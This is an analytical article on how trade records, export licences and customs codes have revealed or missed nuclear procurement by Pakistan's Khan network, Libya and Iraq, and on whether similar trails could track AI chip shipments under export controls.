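# Tracing nuclear procurement networks and AI chip shipments through trade records

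## What is a procurement trail, and what can it show?

A procurement trail is the records and physical evidence that a purchase leaves between the maker of a good and its final user. It can include an order, a licence, an invoice, a customs form, a bank transfer and sometimes the crate itself. States that tried to build nuclear weapons in secret had to buy equipment abroad, and investigators learned about some of the programmes from these purchases. The best-known cases are Iraq, Iran and the network through which the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan sold enrichment equipment to other governments. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and analysts now also ask whether chip shipments leave a trail that leads to a large computing site.

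### What a centrifuge plant and an AI cluster have to buy

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) identifies producing the fissile material as the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. A state can make plutonium in a reactor, or it can enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin-walled cylinder so fast that the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate near the wall. One machine separates very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them with pipes, valves, pumps and pressure gauges.

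A centrifuge's spinning cylinder has to survive enormous stress. Designers make it from maraging steel (a very strong nickel steel), high-strength aluminium alloy or carbon fibre, and a country whose industry cannot produce these to the right quality has to import them. The Arms Control Association's *Sanctions Seen Slowing Iran Nuclear Work* reported that UN experts had listed ten "choke point items" that Iran needed for its enrichment programme and found hard to make at home. Some of the ten fell outside international controls. But Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controllable materials. If so, the absence of suspicious imports from a country's trade records is weak evidence that it has no centrifuge plant.

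AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors that do the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the Nvidia H100's release price at $34,000 in 2022, a single chip's power draw at around 1,000 watts, and total shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million by late 2025. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes how manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards, which go into servers and then into data-centre racks. A cluster is many such chips networked to work on a single task. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the most powerful cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed some 300 megawatts.

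Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them is a poor measure of a cluster. Analysts use the H100-equivalent instead, a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100. For a stock of *n* identical chips:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = n \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100. A million TPUv7s therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratio is based on the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. Calculating it also requires knowing the chip's model, and a customs form that gives only a broad product class, a weight and a price may not identify the model.

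### One pressure transducer, from maker to user

In an imaginary purchase, a trading company in country B wants forty pressure transducers from an American manufacturer. These sensors turn the pressure of a gas into an electrical signal. *Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, explains that the better types can measure the pressure of uranium hexafluoride in a centrifuge plant and are also used in chemical works and semiconductor factories. That makes them dual-use items, which are goods with both civilian and weapons uses. They cost around $1,000 each.

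The first record is the customer's enquiry to the maker. The maker replies with a pro forma invoice that sets out the goods, quantity and price, and if the customer agrees, it places an order. Both firms keep the enquiry and the invoice in their files, and outsiders see them only if the maker volunteers them or an investigator with legal powers demands them.

Because these transducers are on a control list, the maker applies for an export licence, which is government permission to send a particular item to a named buyer for a named use. The US licensing office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, distinguishes several parties on the application. The purchaser makes the deal, an intermediate consignee handles the goods on the way, the ultimate consignee receives them, and the end user uses them. One firm can fill more than one role. Here the trading company is the purchaser, and it names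 a chemical works in B as the end user. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls, licence files are closed to the public unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest, although a congressional committee with jurisdiction can obtain them.

The next records are the shipping papers, which the US government guide *Common Export Documents* describes. The commercial invoice is the seller's bill, and customs officers use it to value the goods. The packing list gives cartons, weights and markings. Sea freight travels under a bill of lading, which is a contract between the owner of the goods and the carrier, and air freight under an air waybill. The seller, the carrier and the buyer's agent keep copies.

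The exporter also files a customs record, which declares this one shipment at the border. The United States requires it when goods under one product code are worth more than $2,500 or when the item needs a licence. Forty licensed transducers therefore need a declaration, but a maker who mistakes them for ordinary gauges and ships only two might not file one. Federal agencies may use the declarations to enforce export law, but *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), bars disclosure to private researchers and foreign governments without special authorisation.

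For ships arriving in the United States, the eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* lists 22 data fields open to the public, including the shipper, the consignee, a description of the goods and the container number. An importer can have its own name and its suppliers' names withheld for two years at a time, without showing that disclosure would hurt it. For departing ships, the rule forbids copying the consignee's name. Advance data on air, truck and rail cargo are exempt from routine disclosure under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance electronic information for air, truck, and rail cargo* (2012). Forty small, costly sensors would probably go by air, so the American side of this sale would leave almost no public record except about $40,000 in a monthly total.

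Country B's customs service takes its own declaration when the cartons arrive, and some governments release such data. *World Trade Data* (2010), a survey of trade data services, found that private companies typically sell the transaction records, while public bodies often provide the statistics for free. The bank that handles the payment has another record, which may help banks and financial investigators identify who supplied the trading company's money.

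The last records in the trail concern delivery and installation, such as a signed receipt, a serial number in a maintenance log or a note of an engineer's visit. Some authorities require some of these records. The Czech nuclear regulator, SÚJB, for example, requires importers of certain nuclear items to record the handover and keep the end user's written confirmation. US officials can also check after shipment whether goods are at the location stated in the licence. But outsiders see a hidden plant's installation records only if inspectors get in or someone defects.

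### The code on the customs form

Both customs declarations classify the transducers by an HS code, a number from the Harmonized System. According to the World Customs Organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, more than 200 countries and economies use the system, which has over 5,000 six-digit groups and covers more than 98 per cent of goods trade. Each pair of digits narrows the category. Chapter 90 covers optical, measuring and medical instruments, heading 9026 covers instruments that measure liquids or gases, and subheading 9026.20 covers those that measure pressure. Countries add their own digits to these six, for a total of up to ten in the American and European schedules.

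Customs code 9026.20 was designed for tariffs and statistics, and it puts a controlled pressure transducer in the same class as a cheap workshop gauge. Versino and colleagues tried to separate the two by price. They took two years of monthly exports under the code to one anonymised country, divided value by quantity, and kept the months in which the average item cost between $800 and $1,200. This filter yields leads worth following up, but it fails when a month's exports mix many cheap gauges with a few expensive transducers, because only an average price can be calculated from the published statistics.

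How much a code can tell an analyst depends on two proportions, which Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, multiply:

$$P(\text{nuclear} \mid \text{HS}) = P(\text{nuclear} \mid \text{NSG}) \times P(\text{NSG} \mid \text{HS})$$

NSG stands for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the exporting states that keep the common control lists. The last term is the share of trade under a code that meets a control-list specification, and the term before it is the share of those goods that goes to nuclear use. As an invented example, if one in fifty instruments traded under a code is a controlled type, and one in twenty of those goes to a nuclear site, then one in a thousand instruments under the code goes to a nuclear site. Experts supplied rough orders of magnitude for the real calculation, and only 17 commodities, which do not include pressure instruments, scored high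 enough to enter the atlas.

### False buyers and indirect routes

Suppose now that the chemical works never ordered anything, and that the real customer is an enrichment plant in country C. The trading company is then a front company, a firm that buys in its own name to hide the end user. Sending the goods through B on the way to C is transshipment, which is also common in legitimate trade. Diversion means sending goods to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. If the enrichment plant were in B, the goods could be diverted to it by road without crossing a border, and no customs service would record the move.

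In a real case with the same outline, an American who ran a company in Tehran sent carbon fibre from the United States to Iran through Luxembourg and Dubai in 2008, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.N. Panel Reports “Drastic” Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement*. British authorities intercepted a later shipment of the same material sent through the United Kingdom.

The exporting and importing countries report the same trade independently, so an indirect route sometimes shows up as a difference between their figures, called a mirror gap. American data might show forty transducers leaving for B while B's data show none arriving, perhaps because the cartons only changed planes there. Freight costs, late reporting and differences in classification also open gaps, so a gap is little more than a reason to investigate. Some databases adjust the two figures to agree, which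 helps economists but removes the gaps an investigator might want to see.

### Four kinds of evidence

Stewart's *Open Source and Trade Data for Non-proliferation* (2014) sorts trade data mainly by origin: states' declarations to international bodies, states' own records, data held by businesses, information gathered by intelligence and enforcement agencies, and material a programme publishes when it seeks suppliers. Sorting the evidence by the question it can answer is more useful for tracing a purchase.

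| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| National trade totals | How much of a class of goods did one country buy from another in a given month or year? | The firms, and the exact product |
| Shipment-level customs records | Which firm sent a consignment to which, and when? | Whether the receiver is the end user |
| Suppliers' own files | Which model did the customer want, and to what specification? | What the customer did with it |
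| Seized cargo | What is physically in the box? | How much got past the inspectors |

*Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) points out that most analysts of nuclear trade have worked with national totals, which contain no company names. These totals are also less useful for rare goods, because the European Union and a number of other countries keep figures confidential when they would reveal a single shipment, such as a lone order of specialised equipment. Shipment-level records include company names, but their product descriptions often lack the detail needed to establish whether an item is controlled.

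Suppliers' files can hold the earliest evidence, because an enquiry comes before a sale and stays on record even if the supplier refuses. The IAEA Bulletin's *Unfair Trade* (2009) describes a proposal to give the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, more information on procurement enquiries and export denials. The committee that considered it adopted no specific recommendations. Seizures can reveal goods that trade documents leave out. The Jerusalem Post's *UN experts' report shows Iran's deceptive procurement tactics* mentions titanium tubes inside steel pipes, which would not have appeared on a truthful-looking invoice for steel pipe. But seizures only show the shipments that were caught, and the UN Panel of Experts (2011), writing about Iranian arms shipments, thought it likely that other transfers had gone undetected.

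### Three tests, and a deadline

A trail may show that something is being bought, who is buying it, and where it ends up. Evidence for one of these can be strong even when there is none for the others. An unusual series of shipments of $1,000 pressure instruments to a country with little industry to use them would suggest a purchase worth explaining, but it wouldn't be enough to identify any of the firms involved. The trading company would appear on the bill of lading, but linking that company to the plant in C would take ownership records, evidence of the payment, or an employee willing to talk.

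The destination is usually the hardest to establish, because most records end at delivery. To narrow it down, investigators can calculate the unaccounted-for balance, which is the goods known to have arrived minus those known to have left, been used up or been found on site. If forty transducers reached B, ten were sent abroad again, five broke and an inspector counts twenty at the chemical works, five are unaccounted for. Those five may be in a centrifuge plant or just in storage.

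All three findings can also come too late. Arterburn and colleagues give an example of the speed possible with commercial data. From a weekly batch of 6,179 new shipments, their software flagged 46 that appeared to involve companies already on American or Japanese lists. The analysts began to investigate after about an hour's review and circulated a report within two days of the cargo's arrival, which was fast but too late to stop the ship. Whether two days is soon enough depends on what a government plans to do. It has to intercept a shipment before delivery, but an inspection months later could still find a plant that hasn't yet enriched any uranium, or a hall of servers that don't yet have power.

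## How did purchases give away the Khan network, and how late?

European officials noticed Pakistan trying to buy centrifuge equipment in 1975, within weeks of the first known enquiry. Britain did not restrict the goods until November 1978, and by then Khan's laboratory had already enriched uranium. Khan later sold the technology to other countries for about sixteen years before governments shut the business down in 2003 and 2004.

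### Inverters for Rawalpindi

In May 1972 Khan took a job with a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German consortium that developed centrifuges to make reactor fuel. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. The buying had started by August 1975, when S.A. Butt, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, asked a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which supply alternating current at a chosen frequency. A centrifuge motor needs a frequency many times higher than the 50 cycles a second of European mains current.

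Pakistan also approached the British arm of Emerson Electric, an American manufacturer, about an inverter. Very little came of this, to judge by *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), an archive's summary of a British government letter. Dutch officials noted the approach in October 1975, on the sidelines of a Urenco security meeting, but neither they nor the Germans proposed any further action. The inverter was an unclassified model, so the enquiry didn't point to a leak of secrets from the Netherlands. Inverters also had many uses outside the nuclear industry, and nobody yet counted Pakistan as a sensitive country. That same month, by Laufer's account, Khan lost his enrichment work at the Dutch firm as the authorities there grew worried about him. Taken together, the two events would have been a good reason to suspect a leak, but nobody seems to have connected them.

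The next warning came from the manufacturer. *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig, 2014) reconstructs the affair from British government files. In late 1976 E.S. Harris, who ran Emerson's company in Swindon, told the state-owned British Nuclear Fuels about a £400,000 order for inverters. The customer was TEAM Industries, a West German consultancy buying for the government ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Harris, whose company had sold similar inverters to British Nuclear Fuels, thought these were for centrifuges. Staff at British Nuclear Fuels checked the specification and agreed that it fitted only centrifuges. An official at the Ministry of Defence still thought the order might be innocent.

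British officials then waited nine months for an answer from Bonn, hoping that German export law would apply to a German buyer. In September 1977 the German export office replied that it, too, believed the inverters were for an enrichment plant, but that German law did not cover goods that a British company made and exported. British government lawyers thought that TEAM was the real supplier, which would have made the sale Germany's responsibility. Britain had no export controls on inverters, and Emerson shipped the first batch that autumn. In October the Ministry of Defence calculated that one inverter could run 1,000 centrifuges, and that the full order could run enough of them to enrich uranium for ten or more weapons a year. It advised stopping the export.

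In March 1978 Harris reported a bigger enquiry, worth £2 million, from a purchasing agent called Weargate. The Pakistanis said these inverters were for a textile mill. Christopher Burdess, a British diplomat in Islamabad, knew the factory and knew it had no means of spinning cloth. Yet he advised against blocking the sale, because a refusal might drive the buyers to more secretive methods. When British officials asked for American help, Joseph Nye of the State Department questioned the quality of their intelligence. His colleagues were more concerned about a plutonium plant that Pakistan wanted from France. According to Laufer, Pakistan first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, during these exchanges.

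On 21 July 1978, Frank Allaun, a Labour MP and anti-nuclear campaigner, asked whether the government had considered TEAM's purchase of inverters for Pakistan (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W*, 1978). Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that equipment "specially designed" for centrifuges had not needed a licence at the time but now did. Earlier histories say the government began to take the purchases seriously when Allaun asked his question. Craig's files indicate that it had begun to do so about nineteen months earlier, but Allaun got the story into the national newspapers. He never revealed his source, though some writers suspect it was a disillusioned purchasing agent in Germany.

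*Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a news report that Emerson had refused to abandon a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters. One consignment left the port of Tilbury in August 1978, and officials told Allaun that it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. He was still demanding an explanation a year later, in Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979).

From 9 November 1978, British exporters needed a licence for any inverter with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz, a minister said in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979). This rule was easier to enforce than the one Benn had described, because officials can measure a frequency but have to know the designer's intent to decide whether equipment is "specially designed" for centrifuges. But Allaun claimed that a third of the order had already gone to Pakistan and that the rest was finished and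 waiting in the factory.

It is hard to say how much the control slowed Pakistan down. *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a letter in the Foreign Office's files, which had argued that several countries made inverters and that refusals might cause only a delay. *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes a bleaker assessment, in which the Pakistani buyer already had similar inverters, engineers trained to maintain them, and enough design information for an ordinary electronics manufacturer to make more.

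British and American diplomats asked other exporting countries to refuse as well. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*, the US government had made about 300 such approaches by August 1981, and its arms control agency credited the resulting controls with delaying Pakistan's nuclear program by two years. The agency had helped write the approaches, so it was judging its own work. The buyers also adapted. Henderson (2004), in *Musharraf's Mess*, recalled reporting in December 1980 that inverters bought in Canada had gone to a trading company in Dubai.

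Investigators followed the inverter papers as far as Rawalpindi, but not to the plant. In December 1978 an Australian diplomat who had been to Kahuta, east of the city, told Burdess about a "frenzy" of construction there. The diplomat thought the buildings were part of a nuclear weapons programme.

### From buying to selling

A network that buys for one country can buy for others without changing its suppliers or methods. Laufer repeats reports that in the mid-1980s Khan began to order twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and that Western intelligence services apparently assumed they were all for Pakistan. A supplier could not have told the extra orders from the rest. Khan also had old stock to sell because Pakistan was replacing its first centrifuge, the aluminium-rotor P1, with the P2, which has a stronger rotor of maraging steel and spins faster.

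Iran became the Khan network's first major customer in 1987, according to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006). In 1990 an intermediary who said he spoke for Khan offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment, but the Iraqis suspected a trap. Sales to Libya began in 1997, and sales to North Korea probably began around the same time. Some of the marketing was public. From 1987 Khan's laboratory published technical papers with details that Western governments would have classified, and in 1999 a Pakistani government advertisement about export procedures listed gas centrifuges among the goods.

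Governments learned of these sales mostly from spies and inspectors. The CIA heard in 1989 that Khan was supplying Iran, according to two former officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). Robert Einhorn, who worked on nonproliferation at the State Department from 1991, recalled that officials knew Khan travelled a lot but thought he was importing. In 1995, UN inspectors found the Iraqi memo about the 1990 offer on a farm belonging to Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. In late 1998, American intelligence picked up evidence that Khan was trading enrichment technology for North Korean missiles.

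Pakistan's export records would not have helped much. Lin notes in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* that the country's 2000 export rules automatically exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence, and that Khan had little or no oversight anyway. A cargo did provide evidence in April 2003, when German authorities intercepted a ship in the Suez Canal carrying aluminium tubing for North Korea. The tubing's specifications suggested it was for the outer casings of P2 centrifuges.

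### The Libyan order, from metal to ship

Libya was the most ambitious customer. It bought 20 assembled P1 centrifuges in 1997, with components for about 200 more, and received two sample P2s in September 2000. It also ordered 10,000 P2s, enough to enrich uranium for more than ten weapons a year. Each P2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. The network decided to make them outside Pakistan.

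The aluminium is the easiest part of the order to follow, because the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, obtained hundreds of the metal dealer's papers in 2004. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces a few of them. The dealer was Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. It bought the aluminium from suppliers and brokers in Europe and Russia as preforms, which are tubes and rods that a supplier has partly machined so that a workshop only has to cut them to their final shape.

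Much of it went to Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, in Malaysia. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai and Khan's chief lieutenant, signed a $13 million contract with the company in December 2001 for 25,000 aluminium components. Urs Tinner, a Swiss citizen, helped procure the metal and allegedly oversaw production. SCOPE's representatives later said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

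One delivery note lists a tube 2,300 millimetres long, with an outer diameter of 212 millimetres and an inner diameter of 168. SCOPE turned each such tube into two outer casings for P2s. At the density of aluminium, one tube weighs about 82 kilograms, so the casings for 10,000 machines would take 5,000 tubes and about 400 tonnes of metal. An oilfield supplier could plausibly order that much, so the dimensions are a better clue than the quantity, but only for someone who already knows the size of a P2 casing. Most of these preforms probably went through no licensing check. ISIS singles out one item on a June 2002 invoice that was on the control lists, high-strength tubes for P1 rotors.

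Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, put SCOPE's share of the components at only 15 percent. Among the other suppliers, a Swiss firm machined aluminium into motor housings, which went to Turkey, where another workshop inserted the motors. A South African company built equipment for feeding gas into the centrifuges and drawing it out. The workshops typically sent finished parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged them there for Libya. A Malaysian customs officer would therefore have seen aluminium parts going to a trading company in Dubai, with nothing on the form to suggest Libya.

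SCOPE began shipping in December 2002 and had probably sent four consignments by August 2003. That month British intelligence received a tip that another was about to leave the factory for Libya, and American satellites tracked it. The German ship BBC China, sailing from Dubai to Libya, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where authorities seized five containers with components for 1,000 centrifuges on 4 October. The parts were in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, according to *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006), so investigators could identify the maker without the shipping papers.

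### What reached Libya anyway

The authorities missed a container of P2 components aboard the BBC China. It reached Libya on the ship in March 2004, and the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, reported it to American intelligence and the IAEA. The Libyans warned that more of their orders might still arrive.

By December 2003 Libya had many P2 centrifuge components but could not assemble a complete machine. Albright and Hinderstein found that no maraging steel rotor tubes had arrived under the order, and the South African company had tried to make such rotors and failed. Libya did have the P1s, many of the machine tools and furnaces for its own workshop, and 1.87 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. It also had drawings for almost all of a 1960s Chinese warhead.

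Investigators learned much of this from Libya. Gaddafi renounced the weapons programme on 19 December 2003, and ten days later Libyan officials gave the IAEA a timeline of more than twenty years of undeclared work. They handed over the warhead documents in two plastic shopping bags, and a search of cargo for centrifuge parts would probably have missed those documents.

American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the seizure finally persuaded Gaddafi to give up his nuclear program. It may have settled his decision, but his son had approached British intelligence in March 2003, about seven months before the ship reached Taranto.

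### The Karni case

Pakistan was still buying for its own weapons programme in 2003, and in one case a warning reached American officials before the goods did any harm. In *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks*, Kerr describes purchases by Asher Karni, an Israeli who ran a trading company in South Africa. Between March and August 2003, Karni obtained three American oscilloscopes, which can record data from weapons tests, and re-exported them to two companies in Pakistan. He was acting for Humayun Khan, a Pakistani businessman.

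Karni also ordered 66 triggered spark gaps, which are fast electrical switches that can set off some types of nuclear weapon. Someone had tipped off US officials, who persuaded the manufacturer to disable the devices before Karni sent them to Pakistan through the United Arab Emirates. The authorities arrested him in January 2004 as he tried to enter the United States, and he pleaded guilty that September. Without the tip, Pakistan would have received working spark gaps, and the American records would have shown a sale to a South African company. A Pakistani diplomat denied that Humayun Khan had been buying triggers for the country's nuclear programme.

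### Where each clue came from

| Discovery | Trade and company records | Informants, intercepts and other intelligence | Disclosure by the buying country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverters for Pakistan, 1975–78 | Enquiries and specifications from Emerson | Possibly Allaun's source; a diplomat's visit to Kahuta | None |
| Sales to Iran from 1987 | Nothing known at the time | A report to the CIA in 1989 | Papers that Iran later gave the IAEA, including some on four shipments |
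| The Libyan order, 2000–03 | Dealer's invoices, which ISIS obtained in 2004 | The base in Dubai and the Malaysian production, by March 2002 | Earlier deliveries and the warhead design |
| The BBC China, October 2003 | The maker's logo on the boxes | The tip and the satellite tracking | The container that arrived in March 2004 |
| Karni's spark gaps, 2003 | The route, as set out in court documents | The warning to US officials | None |

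Of the five cases, only the inverter case began with a company's records, which were useful because Harris recognised what his customer wanted. None began with customs statistics. In the Libyan case, invoices helped investigators reconstruct the supply chain afterwards, but they had been in the dealer's files since 2001 and 2002, when they could have been a warning. After that case, the IAEA founded a unit to analyse nuclear trade.

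The intelligence is harder to assess because the agencies have published little of it. George Tenet, the former CIA director, said of Khan that "we were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms". The Los Angeles Times considered eavesdropping on calls and emails the most likely method. Tinner was also a source. Some reports date his work for the CIA to 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors date the formal relationship to 2003. ISIS points out that in March 2002 he was still complaining about poor-quality tubes, which doesn't fit well with his claim to have falsified some of the parts.

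### Watching or stopping

Governments had chances to act much earlier. Laufer reports that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so that they could monitor him. Einhorn said that the United States could have stopped the network that officials knew about at any time. Officials debated whether to act at once or keep watching until they could eliminate the whole network.

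John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation when Libya gave up its programme, called the outcome "a textbook case of government doing things right". Some evidence supports him. In January 1999 the deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, asked Pakistan's prime minister to end nuclear dealings with North Korea, and he denied there were any. Former Pakistani officials later said that the Americans had never given them hard information. Five years later, with the seized parts and Libya's disclosures as evidence, Secretary of State Colin Powell told President Musharraf that Washington was about to go public, and Pakistan then detained Khan.

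George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, could not see what the waiting had gained, since Iran had meanwhile received centrifuge equipment and knowledge. Libya received the warhead plans in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after American and British agencies had concluded that Khan was running a smuggling ring, with Libya as a suspected customer. Wolf was unsure whether either government knew about the plans before Libya gave them up. The network's members also noticed the surveillance, and in the summer of 2002 they began to shred papers and delete emails, so the agencies lost some of the evidence they were waiting to collect.

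The case for waiting to arrest Khan is weak for the early years. An arrest in the late 1970s could not have hidden an export business that did not yet exist, and the monitoring that followed did not reveal the change from buying to selling. The case is stronger for 2000 and 2001, when the agencies knew of mass production for a major project but not yet where it was happening. Even then, some of what they later uncovered had not begun in 2000. Tahir did not sign the SCOPE contract until December 2001, so an arrest in 2000 might have prevented that factory's work rather than concealed it. It might also have left Tahir and the European suppliers free to continue without Khan.

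By March 2002 the agencies had traced the network's base to Dubai and its production to Malaysia. A British inquiry cited by the Los Angeles Times found that by January 2003 British officials thought it would be dangerous to let Khan continue. The seizure came nine months later, and most of SCOPE's earlier consignments probably left in between. Washington was reluctant to confront Pakistan, an important ally after the attacks of September 2001, and the agencies wanted to protect their sources, but those reasons don't explain why nobody stopped or sabotaged any SCOPE shipment before October 2003. In Karni's case, American officials disabled the spark gaps, let the delivery go ahead, and still had a buyer to arrest.

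## What did Iraq's purchases reveal, and where did they mislead?

Unlike Khan's customers, Iraq bought much of its dual-use equipment in the 1980s with written permission from Western governments. Yet the licence files gave little sign of Iraq's largest enrichment project, which Western agencies did not discover until after the 1991 Gulf War. A decade later, American agencies correctly traced an order of aluminium tubes to Iraq, but most of the agencies were wrong about what the tubes were for.

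### Licences for almost everything

*U.S. Military Items Exported or Transferred to Iraq in the 1980s* (1994), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts 771 licences that the Commerce Department approved for dual-use exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990. The department rejected only 39 applications. Most of the approved goods were computers and other electronics, with some machine tools and civilian helicopters. The licences were worth $1.5 billion in total, but three of them, for heavy trucks, accounted for more than $1 billion, and the buyers cancelled those orders before anything was shipped. The New York Times put the value of the goods actually shipped at $500 million, so treating the licence total as a measure of trade would have overstated it threefold.

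Officials had few legal grounds for refusing. American national security controls applied to a list of mainly Communist countries that did not include Iraq. In 1982, Washington had also removed Iraq from its list of states that support terrorism, which lifted another set of restrictions. Commerce officials told GAO that they could not deny Iraq most strategic goods unless they expected Iraq to pass the goods on to a country on the national security list.

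They also didn't always ask the people who would have recognised nuclear equipment. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, the Wisconsin Project's study of the licence records, found that the department had broken its own rules by failing to send nuclear cases to the Energy Department. Front companies for every known nuclear, chemical and missile site in Iraq had bought American computers. That pattern is much easier to see with a list of the sites, which a licensing officer in 1987 probably didn't have.

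One warning came from a manufacturer, as in the case of Emerson's inverters. In 1989 the American company Consarc told the Commerce Department that it intended to sell Iraq a high-performance furnace that could help a nuclear programme. Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts* says the White House stopped the sale in 1990, when the furnaces were already in crates. The licensing system could no longer have stopped it, because on 1 July the United States and its allies had dropped controls on thirty categories of equipment, including this type of furnace.

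### German help with centrifuges

The centrifuge programme depended more on Germany. The Iraq Survey Group was the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion. Its 2004 account, *Nuclear*, dates the decisive help to August 1988, when German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad. More engineers followed with documents based on Urenco's technology. The German company H&H Metalform sold Iraq nine flow-forming machines, which thin a metal tube by rolling it over a rod called a mandrel. Iraq still could not make rotors from maraging steel, so in 1990 it bought about 20 carbon fibre cylinders from a German supplier.

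Iraqi officials later said the H&H machines were for making 122 mm rockets, and flow-forming machines can do that. The fittings on some other equipment were harder to reconcile with a non-nuclear use. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 1992 article by the inspectors Davis and Kay, lists a flow-forming machine that came with mandrels and rollers for one particular job, and a welder with a special feature for holding rotor tubes. In their official report, the inspectors concluded that such fixtures "remove most doubt as to the intended uses". They also cautioned that identifying a machine's manufacturer does not identify the firm that supplied it to Iraq.

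The bulk purchases were a poor guide to Iraq's progress in building centrifuges. By mid-1990, according to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq had built four test machines. It had imported enough aluminium tubing for 2,500 centrifuge housings and for 6,000 of the pumps used with them, and enough iron cores for 10,000 motors. An analyst who counted motor cores would have expected four times as many centrifuges as one who counted housings.

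### Why nobody noticed the electromagnetic plant

Iraq's main route to a bomb was electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War. The machine, called a calutron, sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a curve of radius

$$r = \frac{1}{B}\sqrt{\frac{2mV}{q}}$$

where *B* is the strength of the field, *V* the voltage that accelerates the atoms, *q* their charge and *m* their mass. Only the mass differs between the two isotopes, so the radii differ by a factor of √(238/235), or about 0.6 per cent. In a machine with a radius of one metre, as in several Iraqi versions, that is about 6 millimetres. Collectors can catch the two beams separately, but only with a very large magnet.

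Iraq began experimenting in 1982 and started to build a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, in late 1987. The main hall had room for 70 separators. Davis and Kay estimate that a full plant running as designed could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. When the war began, 8 separators were running and 17 more were being assembled.

All the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics were uncontrolled goods that any research laboratory could buy. The magnets' iron cores were the most conspicuous purchase because their pole pieces were 4.5 metres across. Iraq's State Electric Establishment, a believable customer for heavy iron, ordered the cores from a European foundry as rough castings. Iraqi workshops machined them to their final shape, so the foundry's drawing did not reveal that they were for a calutron. A Yugoslav firm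 built the Tarmiya buildings to Iraqi designs, which Iraq then reused for a second plant at Ash Sharqat.

Some of this was deliberate. Iraqi officials told inspectors they had rejected another enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, partly because they expected its purchases to attract attention. Making the difficult parts at home also attracted less attention, as building an AI cluster from domestic chips might.

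Analysts' expectations also helped Iraq. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a press report from the time of the inspections, reported that most experts had expected Iraq to use centrifuges. Calutrons seemed slow and wasteful by comparison, although the Los Angeles Times (1991) noted that no other method was so fully described in the scientific literature. The Iraqis had improved on the wartime design with modern computer controls. Davis and Kay call the oversight a major intelligence error, but leave open whether the number of ordinary parts should have raised suspicion.

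The physicist Gsponer (2001) rejects the idea that nobody knew of Iraq's interest in calutrons, saying he worked it out in 1979. He didn't write a report on it until 1995, four years after inspectors exposed the programme, so his account is weak evidence that others could have done the same.

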